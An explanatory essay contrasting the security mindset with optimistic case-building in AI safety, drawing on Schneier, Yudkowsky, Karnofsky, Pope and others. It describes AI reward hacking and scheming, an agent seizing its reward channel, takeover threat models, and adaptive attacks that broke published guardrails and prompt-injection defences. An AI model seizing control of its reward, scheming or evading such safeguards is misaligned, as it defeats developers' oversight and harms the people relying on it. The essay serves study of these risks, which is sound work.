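# The security mindset and optimistic case-building in AI risk analysis, and how to test a proposal against the pessimist's view

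## What is the security mindset, and what is the alternative?

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety rests on. The term comes from computer security, where anyone who builds a login page has to expect attacks on it. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, think proposals in their field should be examined the same way. Others look for ways a plan could succeed and gather arguments and evidence that it will, which can be called optimistic case-building. The choice between these approaches matters because many of the proposals concern AI systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can test them by trying them out.

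Most of these proposals concern alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Misalignment is often mundane. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, lists dishonesty, disobedience and laziness among the faults of current models, along with reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task but not its purpose. Scheming is more worrying. Researchers use the term for a model that pretends to do its task while pursuing a goal of its own that is unrelated to the task. Barak's impression in July 2026 was that models mostly did not scheme, though he did not rule out that they will as they grow more capable.

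A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Older industries used safety cases long before AI. Nuclear regulators demand redundancy, explicit estimates of uncertainty and continuous auditing of the safety case's assumptions. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out, these regulators do not accept a good expected outcome as sufficient. A safety case needs both optimistic case-building, to construct the argument, and the security mindset, to check its assumptions for a false one.

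### Schneier's essay

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, gave the best-known description of the security mindset in 2008. He and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found no ants, only a card for requesting them by post. His friend was surprised that ants could be posted. Schneier wrote in *The Security Mindset* that he found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he told it to. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid containing an identifier unique to each owner, which people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint his on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

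Both tricks work without technical skill and while the products function as designed. The ant company assumes that whoever fills in the card wants the ants, and the SmartWater scheme relies on the assumption that only the rightful owner will apply the liquid. Both assumptions hold for nearly every customer, so a designer who tests the product on ordinary customers will probably never notice having made them.

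Schneier wrote that good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how to make them fail. He blamed the lack of this mindset for insecure voting machines, payment cards and medical devices, whose designers were too busy getting them to work. He also suspected that it is much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. One hopeful sign he saw was an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which students wrote security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving the attendant only her last name, and wondered who else could do the same. Schneier's point was that she noticed the possible weakness. Whether the dealership should care is a separate question that depends on factors such as its liability and insurance.

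Several of Schneier's readers objected that he had been unfair to engineers, who study failure all the time. One gave the example of a bolt that joins two expensive castings. A careful engineer may choose a weaker bolt so that it breaks under stress and the castings survive. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, made a better distinction. He said engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security professionals consider failures that an intelligent opponent, who can look for weak points, causes deliberately. He added that in practice the engineer is often the better one to listen to, because accidents can be orders of magnitude more common than malice.

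Fifteen years after the essay, the term still had no common definition. For *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the mindset and identified three activities in their accounts: monitoring for anything odd, investigating whether the oddity hides a flaw, and evaluating whether the flaw matters in its wider setting. Popular accounts tend to leave out evaluation, and without it the mindset becomes a source of alarming stories. The interviews show how people who claim the mindset describe their own thinking, but they do not test whether those people find more flaws than anyone else.

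### From computer security to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, applied Schneier's contrast to AI safety in *AI safety mindset*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong whose current version dates from August 2017. He wrote that researchers should ask how a new idea for making AI safe could fail before they ask how it could succeed.

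His central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a very generally intelligent agent. AIXI chooses whatever actions will maximise a number that arrives through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control that channel and use it to train the agent, as one trains a dog with treats. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent could collect far more reward by seizing the channel from its creators. Hay saw how the channel could be misused, just as someone with the security mindset sees that SmartWater could be put on another person's valuables. *AI safety mindset* stresses that seizing the channel would not be a malfunction, because the formal design specifies exactly that preference.

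Yudkowsky acknowledged that the two fields differ. Burglars exist however good the locksmith's work is, but an AI system should not be an adversary at all if its designers succeed. He called that a large "if" and thought that succeeding takes a similar kind of scrutiny. Later in 2017, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he distinguished the full security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", his term for imagining attacks and blocking each one without removing the assumptions that make them possible.

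People with more experience of defending real computers have also applied security thinking to AI alignment. In *Security Mindset*, elspood, a pseudonymous practitioner who had attacked and defended systems for a living since 2000, drew on that work to list principles for alignment. The first is that alignment, like security, will not happen by accident. Academic papers have borrowed particular practices from cybersecurity. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends several standard ones, including overlapping defences, red teaming (paying friendly experts to attack the system) and planning on the assumption that someone will eventually get in.

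### Building the case for success

According to abramdemski's LessWrong wiki entry *Security Mindset*, a good security argument rests on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and ends in a meaningful guarantee. Optimistic case-building, the search for ways a plan could work, allows many assumptions that are merely plausible, and concludes that things could go well, or probably will. To make such a case, a writer must still lay out a complete path from the present to the good outcome and state the assumptions, so that a critic can say which step fails.

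The best example is a 2023 argument by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for what he called "success without dignity". He was responding to Yudkowsky, who thought humanity's prospects were nearly hopeless. Karnofsky warned at the start that his sketch would lack security mindset and that anyone, including him, could easily name ways it could fail. He offered it because a complete picture helps others understand his view and push back on it.

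Karnofsky starts from unpromising conditions, supposing that the research fields devoted to catastrophic risk from misaligned AI hardly grow and produce no surprising insights. Developers then train a system of roughly human-level ability in the usual way, by having it predict large amounts of text and then using reinforcement learning to reward the outputs that human judges prefer. He thinks danger is likely by default at this stage but not assured, because nobody knows whether deceiving the judges would earn more reward, or whether high ability brings ambitious goals with it. A system trained on so much human writing may also learn "do what the supervisor is hoping for" more readily than "do whatever earns reward". The danger depends, too, on how supervisors check the system's work, since judging only the outcome leaves more room to train deception by mistake than checking each step.

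Some fairly simple measures could improve the odds that human-level AI systems do as their developers intend. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue as strongly as they can that other AI systems are dangerous, and people could check a random sample of those arguments in depth. Developers could also attack their own systems intensively, which companies might do anyway for fear of lawsuits. If some combination of luck and effort is enough, the world will have aligned human-level systems, and they may greatly outnumber the misaligned ones.

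Somebody else, more careless or more malicious, may still build a dangerous system, which Karnofsky calls the deployment problem. But by this point a large workforce of trustworthy AI systems can help. They might find a method of alignment that takes few resources and also works on more capable successors, demonstrate the danger clearly enough that governments set standards and monitor developers, or find and patch security holes so fast that defenders outpace attackers. Any of these would keep misaligned systems rare, and the advantage could then reinforce itself.

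Karnofsky names three objections to the picture: AI systems might advance rapidly past human level before anyone has aligned the human-level ones, high ability might bring ambitious and misaligned aims with it, and a few misaligned systems might do fatal damage even when heavily outnumbered. He finds each plausible but less than 50 per cent likely. Together, they could still make failure likely. If each objection had an independent 40 per cent chance of being right, and any one of them would make the plan fail, the plan would succeed only about 22 per cent of the time. Each objection's chance would have to fall to about 20 per cent for the plan to have even odds. The 22 per cent figure is still consistent with Karnofsky's official claim, which is only that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under these conditions is above 10 per cent.

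The models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning. Karnofsky counted that in their favour but guessed that it would not last, and developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. He has remained hopeful. Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, after he had joined the AI developer Anthropic, for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, which has a chapter headed "Holden sees less dignity but has more hope". Wiblin reports that Karnofsky put roughly even odds on things going well even if people remain reckless, while insisting that they are taking far more risk than they should.

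### Method, forecast and temperament

Arguments about these two habits go wrong when people confuse method, forecast and temperament. A method is a way of inquiring, such as searching for failures or for routes to success. A forecast is an estimate of how likely disaster is. A temperament is a general disposition to expect the worst or the best. In the debate over AI, a pessimist thinks current approaches to making advanced AI safe will probably fail, which is a forecast about one technology.

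Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes one of the grimmest forecasts about AI, reject the idea that their view comes from a pessimistic temperament. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to the book, they describe themselves as realists who are more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. People can misjudge their own dispositions, but a gloomy person's argument can still be sound.

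Yudkowsky and Soares's other reply is about method. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years the world will contain exactly eight whales, all of them purple. An inventive writer could fill a book with stories of how that happened, but the stories wouldn't support the prediction, because the outcome is too specific to expect unless something powerful is steering towards it. They think a good outcome from superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, is specific in the same way. Karnofsky instead calls an AI takeover "a pretty specific event" and concludes that the burden of proof lies on whoever calls it nearly certain. Much of their disagreement is about which outcome is the more specific one, and neither side can settle that by producing more stories.

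A hopeful person can search for failures as well as anyone. Barak asks his readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, then works backwards through the possible causes, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to a small group that uses AI to seize power. He guesses that a disaster would come from many lesser problems at once, which he calls a "hot mess". His search also shows that a remedy for one danger can worsen another, which a list of hopes would probably have missed. For example, restricting powerful models to a trusted few makes misuse harder but a seizure of power easier. Barak still calls himself an optimist and expects that things will more likely than not turn out well. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who tests proposals by looking for any situation in which they fail, was also more hopeful than MIRI's researchers when he spoke to the research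 group AI Impacts in 2019 (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*).

Someone who has grown more pessimistic can also make an optimistic case. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series on the state of AI safety, devotes its third part to reasons for optimism, even though its author had grown more pessimistic about the field's plans.

Temperament and method are harder to separate in daily life than in theory. Schneier wrote that security professionals cannot walk into a shop without noticing how they might shoplift, and that they "just can't help it". The professionals whom Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed mostly valued the habit but also described strain on their mental health, friction at work and damage to personal relationships. Switching between the two methods also seems difficult. Emmett Shear, a programmer who was responsible for both building and securing his company's product,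 commented under Schneier's essay that he could not do both on the same day because trying gave him a headache and never worked.

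## Why can a search for failures find what a good argument for success misses?

A system can work every time anyone uses it and still have many faults, if ordinary use almost never triggers them. Its builder can argue from long experience that it works, and be right about ordinary use, but someone who looks for faults may still find one in an afternoon.

### Rare faults

Yudkowsky illustrated this with numbers in a 2017 dialogue for MIRI between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ (about 10²⁴⁰⁰) possible inputs. Suppose also that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer did not intend. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. A computer that had tried a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang would have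 tried roughly 4 × 10²⁶, and its chance of having found even one bad input would be about 1 in 10²²⁷³.

An attacker studies a program, works out where its designer may have been careless and constructs an input to match, rather than picking inputs at random. In *Password Security*, Unix developers Robert Morris and Ken Thompson (1979) describe a system that gave every user a random password of eight letters and digits. Someone guessing blindly would have needed 112 years to try all the possibilities on a computer of the day. But the program that generated the passwords had only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible starting values, so it could produce only that many passwords. One user tried them all in about a minute of machine time and found every password on the system.

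Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer faces an opponent who may be cleverer. Coral calls this almost right, but says the difficulty comes from selection for unusual outcomes, which doesn't require an opponent. LessWrong's *AI safety mindset* gives an example. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress its sensory data would do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky pointed out that it could score far better by building devices that emit encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key. Each stream would look random until the key arrived, then compress to almost nothing. The AI would find this strategy because it scores highest, without any wish to defeat Schmidhuber's purpose. Whether training a real AI system selects for harmful behaviour in this way is a separate dispute.

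### One design against every attack

*AI safety mindset* also describes a difference in logical form. A bridge builder needs to find a design that stands, ∃d Stands(d), while a security engineer needs to find a design that no attack within the opponents' reach can break, ∃d ∀a ¬Breaks(a, d), where d is a design and a is such an attack. Yudkowsky offers this as a metaphor, and taken literally it oversimplifies, because a bridge also has to stand in every wind and under every load. But engineers can estimate the worst wind and the heaviest load and then add a margin, whereas nobody can list attacks that haven't been invented yet.

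A claim of success is hard to confirm because it covers every possible attack. A single working attack refutes it, while any number of failed attacks only make it more probable. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about published work, noting that a claim to have a defence implicitly covers all attacks, whereas a claim to have an attack requires only one that works. How strongly a clean record supports a claim of success depends on how the testers chose their tests. If a program passes a million tests drawn at random from ordinary use, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million such inputs, but there is no comparable figure for inputs that a clever attacker will choose in the future.

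A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many attacks at once, but only those its model includes. In the late 1990s the US standards agency NIST ran a public contest to choose a new encryption standard, and one candidate, DFC, was claimed to have "provable" security. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* explains that the proofs covered some forms of attack under a particular mathematical model, and that other researchers had since attacked reduced versions of DFC using methods outside that model. DFC's designers agreed that provable security was no panacea beyond its domain. The Unix login program had a similar problem. It gave the same reply to a wrong user name as to a wrong password, but it ran its slow encryption step only when the name was valid. The reply to a valid name therefore took about half a second longer, which revealed which names existed. Morris and Thompson fixed this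 by having the program run the step in both cases.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should presume every new idea, including their own, is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. His best argument concerns motivated reasoning. People who ask a leading question tend to find support for the answer it suggests, so if most proposals are broken, someone who asks "How does this break?" is at least looking for reasons to believe something true. The argument depends on how often proposals fail, so it works for new ciphers, most of which are insecure, but much less well for bridges designed by competent engineers. Yudkowsky thinks AI safety resembles ciphers because most earlier attempts have fallen short of a complete solution.

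An anonymous commenter on *AI safety mindset* agrees that existing approaches to controlling AI look troubling to someone with the security mindset, but objects that many also have more ordinary defects that would probably make them fail first, such as making AI systems a hundred times as expensive. A researcher who works on the security flaw is therefore choosing which of two causes of failure to fix, rather than trading extra effort for safety. The commenter would first look for approaches that might work at all and apply stricter standards later, and guesses that this would have suited the early days of cryptography too. The commenter in effect accepts that the security flaws are real and disputes only when to work on them.

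### Removing an assumption

Yudkowsky uses the way a computer stores passwords to show the deeper skill that ordinary paranoia lacks.

The simplest way to store passwords is to keep them in a file and guard it. This is safe only if nobody unauthorised ever reads the file. Unix began this way, and Morris and Thompson had good reason to distrust it. In the early 1960s, Morris was using a shared computer at MIT while one administrator edited the password file and another edited the daily greeting. A design error in the software swapped their temporary files, and for a time the computer printed everyone's password on every terminal that logged in.

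Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else, so that an attacker has to read both. But the computer must still be able to recover the passwords, so everything needed to do that is on the machine. Whoever gets around the normal controls to read the file can probably read the key the same way, so the scheme still depends on most of the original assumption. Coral asks whether seven keys in seven places would be better. They would mainly add code, any of which might contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

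Coral's solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. The password isn't stored on the disk, so the system no longer relies on keeping the file secret. The Unix designers wanted such a scheme, in which anyone could read both the password file and the program that checked it.

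Hashing still relies on two assumptions, that nobody can reverse the function and that nobody can guess the passwords. The second was often false. Of 3,289 passwords that Morris and Thompson collected, 86 per cent were very short, consisted of five or six letters in a single case, or appeared in dictionaries and lists of names. An attacker with the file could hash likely guesses and look for matches. So the designers made the function slower, urged users to pick longer passwords and added a "salt", a random 12-bit number that the computer attaches to each password before encrypting it. Each password then had 4,096 possible stored forms, so testing one guess against a large collection of passwords took far more work.

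Amber doubts that hashing differs in kind from her own idea and suspects it is only cleverer. The history partly supports her. Morris and Thompson say their design came from countering real attempts to break in, as part of a continuing contest between attackers and defenders. They seem to have learned through ordinary paranoia which assumptions might fail. But hashing also protected against accidents like the one at MIT, which involved no attacker and would probably have been missing from a list of imagined attacks.

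Coral offers an exercise for practising the deeper skill, though she warns that it will probably not work. The exercise is to write down why the system is safe, then rewrite the explanation without words such as "fails", "enough" or "too hard", which express a hope. "Nobody can guess the password" might become "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" (at least 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities) and "no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses". If both are true, the attacker's chance against a given password is at most about 1 in 1,100. One can now check each statement. A password of five lower-case letters has fewer than 24 bits, so the first statement would have been false for many users in Morris and Thompson's collection.

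Yudkowsky was attempting the same exercise for AI. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI [artificial general intelligence] won't want to kill anyone" with factual claims about what a given training method can produce, and admitted that his draft still fell short. He had more success with a smaller case. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power very quickly while running overnight, he replied that a design should not depend on that guess. The developers could measure the system's improvement and have it suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer approved. The design would then rely on the measurement, which could also be wrong, rather than on a forecast of speed.

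The deeper skill also changes how people treat faults that seem to do no damage. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a Princeton CITP blog post responding to Schneier's essay, gives an example. Companies that did not want replies to their emails often sent them from an invented address at donotreply.com. They did not own the domain, and presumably thought it harmless if a few messages went there. Then a man registered it and began receiving replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by thinking carefully about what might be sent to the address. It could also have decided that no good could come of sending mail to a domain it did not control, which would have protected it even if nobody there had foreseen that someone would register the domain.

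For Coral, a harmless failure matters because it shows that a belief about the system is false. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole, even if no one can show how to exploit it. One reader of the Princeton CITP post said he models failures as deliberate attacks even when nobody is attacking, because that is the best way to guarantee that a system works. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the method does not require an enemy.

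### Why layers fail together

Adding defences seems like an obvious way to make up for the faults in any one of them. Suppose an attack must get past five defences, each of which fails against 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, all five will fail against 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 of attacks, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of attacks exploit something the five defences have in common, such as a piece of software they all use, and so defeat every one of them. Each defence still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, so its failure rate p against the other attacks must satisfy 0.02 + 0.98p = 0.10, which gives p ≈ 0.082. The chance that all five fail is then

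0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁵ ≈ 0.02,

or one attack in 50. That is 2,000 times as high as before, although a test of any single defence would give the same 10 per cent in both cases. A sixth defence with the same weakness would barely change the result, whereas a sixth independent one would have cut one in 100,000 to one in a million. And these figures assume that attacks arrive at random. An attacker who finds the common weakness can use it every time.

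Some engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version was then run on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed at once.

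Nobody was trying to make those programs fail. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work apart, and their programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. An experiment with students and one small problem cannot show how often other systems fail together, but it does mean that nobody should multiply failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply. If a single model writes every version, shared mistakes seem even more likely.

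An extra layer can also do harm. In 1926 the designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a wheel that sent each signal back through the other wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which was extremely useful to the codebreakers. Yudkowsky accepts fallbacks as long as they keep the system easy to understand and back up one main defence that its designers have strong reason to trust.

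When safety needs every part of a plan to hold, each added part that could fail lowers the chance of success. Karnofsky's plan, for example, needed all three objections to be wrong. Schneier on Security compares such a system to a chain, which is only as secure as its weakest link. Even a plan with five layers of defence can fail if they all depend on the same assumption and it is wrong.

### Why authors miss their own faults

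Schneier's much-quoted remark is that anyone can design a cipher that he himself cannot break. His 2011 post *Schneier's Law* notes that Charles Babbage had complained of something similar in 1864. People design a cipher, fail to break it and take their failure as evidence that nobody can. This is weak evidence, because the designer tests the cipher with the same gaps in his knowledge that he had when he built it.

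In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier recalls a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day, then broke the client's repaired version in two days. Some designers cannot take the attacker's view even when asked. Coral describes an amateur who, pressed to say what might go wrong with his very weak cipher, worries that it is so strong that a lost password will make the data unrecoverable.

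Designers may also test the wrong thing. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 12 studies that proposed deriving encryption keys from biological material. Several presented passing randomness tests as evidence of strength, but an attacker may be able to reproduce a key even if it looks random. Of the 24 security claims the audit examined, it rated 14 unsupported, 10 partly supported and none fully supported.

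The most extensive record of this kind in AI comes from work on defending image classifiers. More than a decade ago, researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier label a cat as guacamole. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini told alignment researchers that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this one problem. The field had made so little progress despite an advantage over the rest of computer security, which was that a competent tester could check a defence almost automatically. Carlini took one defence from a leading security conference, made a trivial change to the test its designers had used, and saw the classifier's accuracy fall from 92 per cent to about 5.

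Outside tests have had similar results for years. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that critics defeated all ten detection methods in an early study, and later seven of nine defences accepted at a major 2018 conference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then defeated thirteen more, whose developers had tried to follow the standard advice to test a defence against attacks designed for it.

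The same pattern has appeared in defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks adapted to each defence got past published protections that had appeared robust, and warned that such protections give a false sense of security. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that much academic work tests defences only against attacks that aren't adapted to them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average. They think the worst case has barely improved, and that it has become harder to measure because nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer or a limit on what an attacker may type.

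A defence can also look better than it is without any help from an attacker. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) evaluated a guardrail, a filter meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, and kept the attack, the prompts and the judge the same. The guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending only on which text the evaluators let the guardrail read during scoring, so a stronger attack would not have exposed the problem.

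Critics' results need scrutiny too. Zhang argues that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, and that breaking one version of one model may be enough for a paper. He counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers across 16 surveys, and he thinks the incentives favour attacks. A broken defence may still stop most real attempts. The record of broken defences shows that authors' own tests are a poor guide to worst-case performance, but it is weaker evidence about everyday performance.

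Carlini thinks the worst case matters even to people who do not expect an attacker. He argued that if someone trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, the model is unlikely to start doing so by chance. This inference depends on how skilled that person is. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he did not think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

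## Is training an AI system enough like computer security for the comparison to hold?

Passwords and ciphers have to survive people who want to break them. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that nobody is trying to break an AI training method, so habits from computer security are a poor guide to alignment. He was replying to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had described doom as nearly certain, while Pope put its probability at about 5 per cent.

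### Pope's objection

Pope began by noting that most people find the security mindset strange. He took this as a sign that few fields outside security reward it, since otherwise many more people would have acquired the habit. His favourite example of a field that doesn't reward it is raising children, the one case we know of in which a generally intelligent being acquires values. He thought parents would do terribly if they tried to guarantee that a child had exactly the goals they intended.

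Pope also pointed out that machine learning tolerates the kinds of changes that would break a cryptographic system. If someone swaps two neighbouring layers of a language model, it still works almost as well. Researchers can fine-tune copies of a model on separate tasks, add together the resulting changes to its internal numbers, and get one model that is good at several of the tasks. By contrast, if a password system adds the salt after hashing instead of before, the salt becomes almost useless. Pope compared machine learning to quantum mechanics, arguing that both are so odd that intuitions from any older field will mislead.

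These examples are mostly about how well a model performs, but alignment is about what the model uses its abilities for. Pope said that a rocket would explode if someone doubled its fuel tanks at random, while a model twice the size usually trains without trouble. A later essay repeated the comparison, and one reader replied that the relevant question was where the rocket goes. If someone doubles the thrust in one manoeuvre, the rocket will miss the moon even though the engine works perfectly.

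Pope's main argument is that training has no adversary. A filter that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn what gets through. A training method that gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time doesn't become less reliable in this way. Training relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score, and gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a successful method. So Pope considered a 99 per cent method very close to a full solution. He thought developers could close most of the remaining gap by training several models and having them check one another.

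That last step works only if the models tend to go wrong in different ways, and models that share a method and training data may well share faults, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Whether 99 per cent is good enough also depends on how many powerful models people train. With 100 models and independent failures, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. People who agree with Karnofsky that many aligned systems can keep a few misaligned ones in check will find that risk tolerable, but others will not.

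Pope accepted that alignment has adversaries once a model is in use, since users try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules and clever users often succeed. But ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards the inputs that would make it misbehave. People are not robust to every input either. Torture or starvation could make a decent person act badly, and decent people try to avoid both. Pope thought it would be far easier to build an AI that avoids being manipulated than one that nobody can manipulate.

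### The replies

One reader answered that security professionals, unlike software engineers, work with systems that can reason about and respond to what they do. AI developers are building such a system, so they should ask of any proposal what happens if the AI thinks about it. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. He denied only that the training process is an adversary, because a hostile AI that might exist in the future does not make present research adversarial.

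The reader accepted this and still thought that developers need the security mindset. Gradient descent may be neutral, but it searches for a program that scores well on the data and scoring rule the developers chose. The reader thought most choices would produce a misaligned AI, so developers have to look for flaws in their choice before the search starts. Another reader, Eli Tyre, observed that the minds that training creates might reason against the developers, even if the laws of training don't.

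By this point the two sides disagreed about what proportion of the ways to train a powerful AI would produce an aligned one. The reader thought the proportion was small. Pope was more hopeful because large models seem to learn what their developers mean. He cited a study in which a language model called RoBERTa, after enough general training, stopped relying on shortcuts that happened to fit a small set of examples and applied the appropriate linguistic rule instead. This is encouraging evidence about how models generalise, but it comes from a small system with no incentive to mislead anyone.

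The same reader, who lived with three small children, suggested that Pope look into childproofing. Childproofing is a good example of the security mindset, but, as the reader admitted, it protects children from hazards and does little to shape their values. A better reply is that children learn from their parents using an inherited learning strategy, and nobody knows whether an AI will use a similar one. Pope thinks the similarity is considerable, since brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction and partly from reward.

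Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, took a position between the two in the comments on *Useful does not mean secure*, a LessWrong post. He wanted developers to avoid creating a powerful adversary at all, arguing that they would then never need security against one. They would still need very low failure rates. For example, even with nobody working against a detector for misaligned systems, a chance failure could result in an adversary, and the mistake would then be hard to correct. Shah's view assumed gradual progress in AI, and he said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

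Yudkowsky also wants to avoid the contest. He proposed testing a design by asking whether the AI would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the design has a bug, even if the AI is too weak to do that harm today. He and Shah share a goal but disagree about how hard it is to reach. Nate Soares, in a passage quoted in the same discussion, explained why MIRI expected it to be hard. A program may have a dozen flaws, each harmless by itself, that an attacker can chain together, and a powerful search for high-scoring plans can reach similarly strange combinations. Shah doubted that advanced AI would search this way. He argued that an AI that is uncertain about its goal has reason to avoid extreme outcomes, because they are good for only a few of the goals it might have.

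A 2024 post, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, tries to show that training can involve conflict without malice. Developers rely on assumptions about their data and training method. If an assumption is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover the consequences, so the developers would be better off with a less capable one. This puts them in something like a contest with their own system. An earlier version of the argument, *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, gives the example of deleting harmful material from the training data. A sufficiently capable learner might use the remaining data to infer what was deleted.

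The 2024 post uses an example from biology in which Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. In some populations, the number of adults fell because the insects ate more of their own eggs and larvae, while in others the insects developed more slowly or became less fertile. Wade's criterion allowed several solutions, and he did not control which of them he got, even though no adversary was involved. One commenter objected that the argument covers only some assumptions. A false belief about a nuclear reactor can cause a disaster without the reactor learning anything, and an intelligent system might notice that an assumption was false and do nothing about it.

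### Six reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, distinguished six reasons for worst-case thinking in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He noted that they call for different replies when someone says a worry is far-fetched. Much of the argument over the computer security comparison treats worst-case thinking as one thing that either suits AI or doesn't.

| Reason | Example | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
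|---|---|---|
| An intelligent opponent is looking for mistakes | Ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps | The action is odd, but a powerful search favours actions like it. Show that there is no such search, or that it has nothing to find. |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most of the models that training could find are misaligned | It is not far-fetched. The argument should be about how common the bad cases are. |
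| A general solution is worth having | Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message | It may be unlikely, but a solution to the hard case also works in easier ones. |
| Effort counts most in bad situations | A hopeful researcher prepares for alignment to be harder than she expects | It is unlikely, but work on it makes the most difference. |
| Many unlikely things could go wrong | A terrorist gets a job labelling training data and corrupts it | It probably won't happen, but someone should remove it and the many dangers like it. |
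| People plan too hopefully | A team underestimates how long a project will take | Look at how similar plans turned out. |

The last reason, the planning fallacy, came from Ryan Greenblatt. Shlegeris doesn't reply to it, and the reply in the table is only the obvious candidate.

Mary Phuong suggested sorting the reasons into those for expecting things to go badly and those for working on situations in which things go badly. An intelligent opponent, a preponderance of bad possibilities and a habit of hopeful planning are reasons to expect trouble. The wish for a general solution and the search for the most useful work are reasons to study trouble, and someone can accept both while forecasting success. The long list of unlikely mishaps is mainly a reason to study trouble, because each mishap is improbable, but it can also affect the forecast. If a hundred independent mishaps each had a 0.5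 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 39 per cent.

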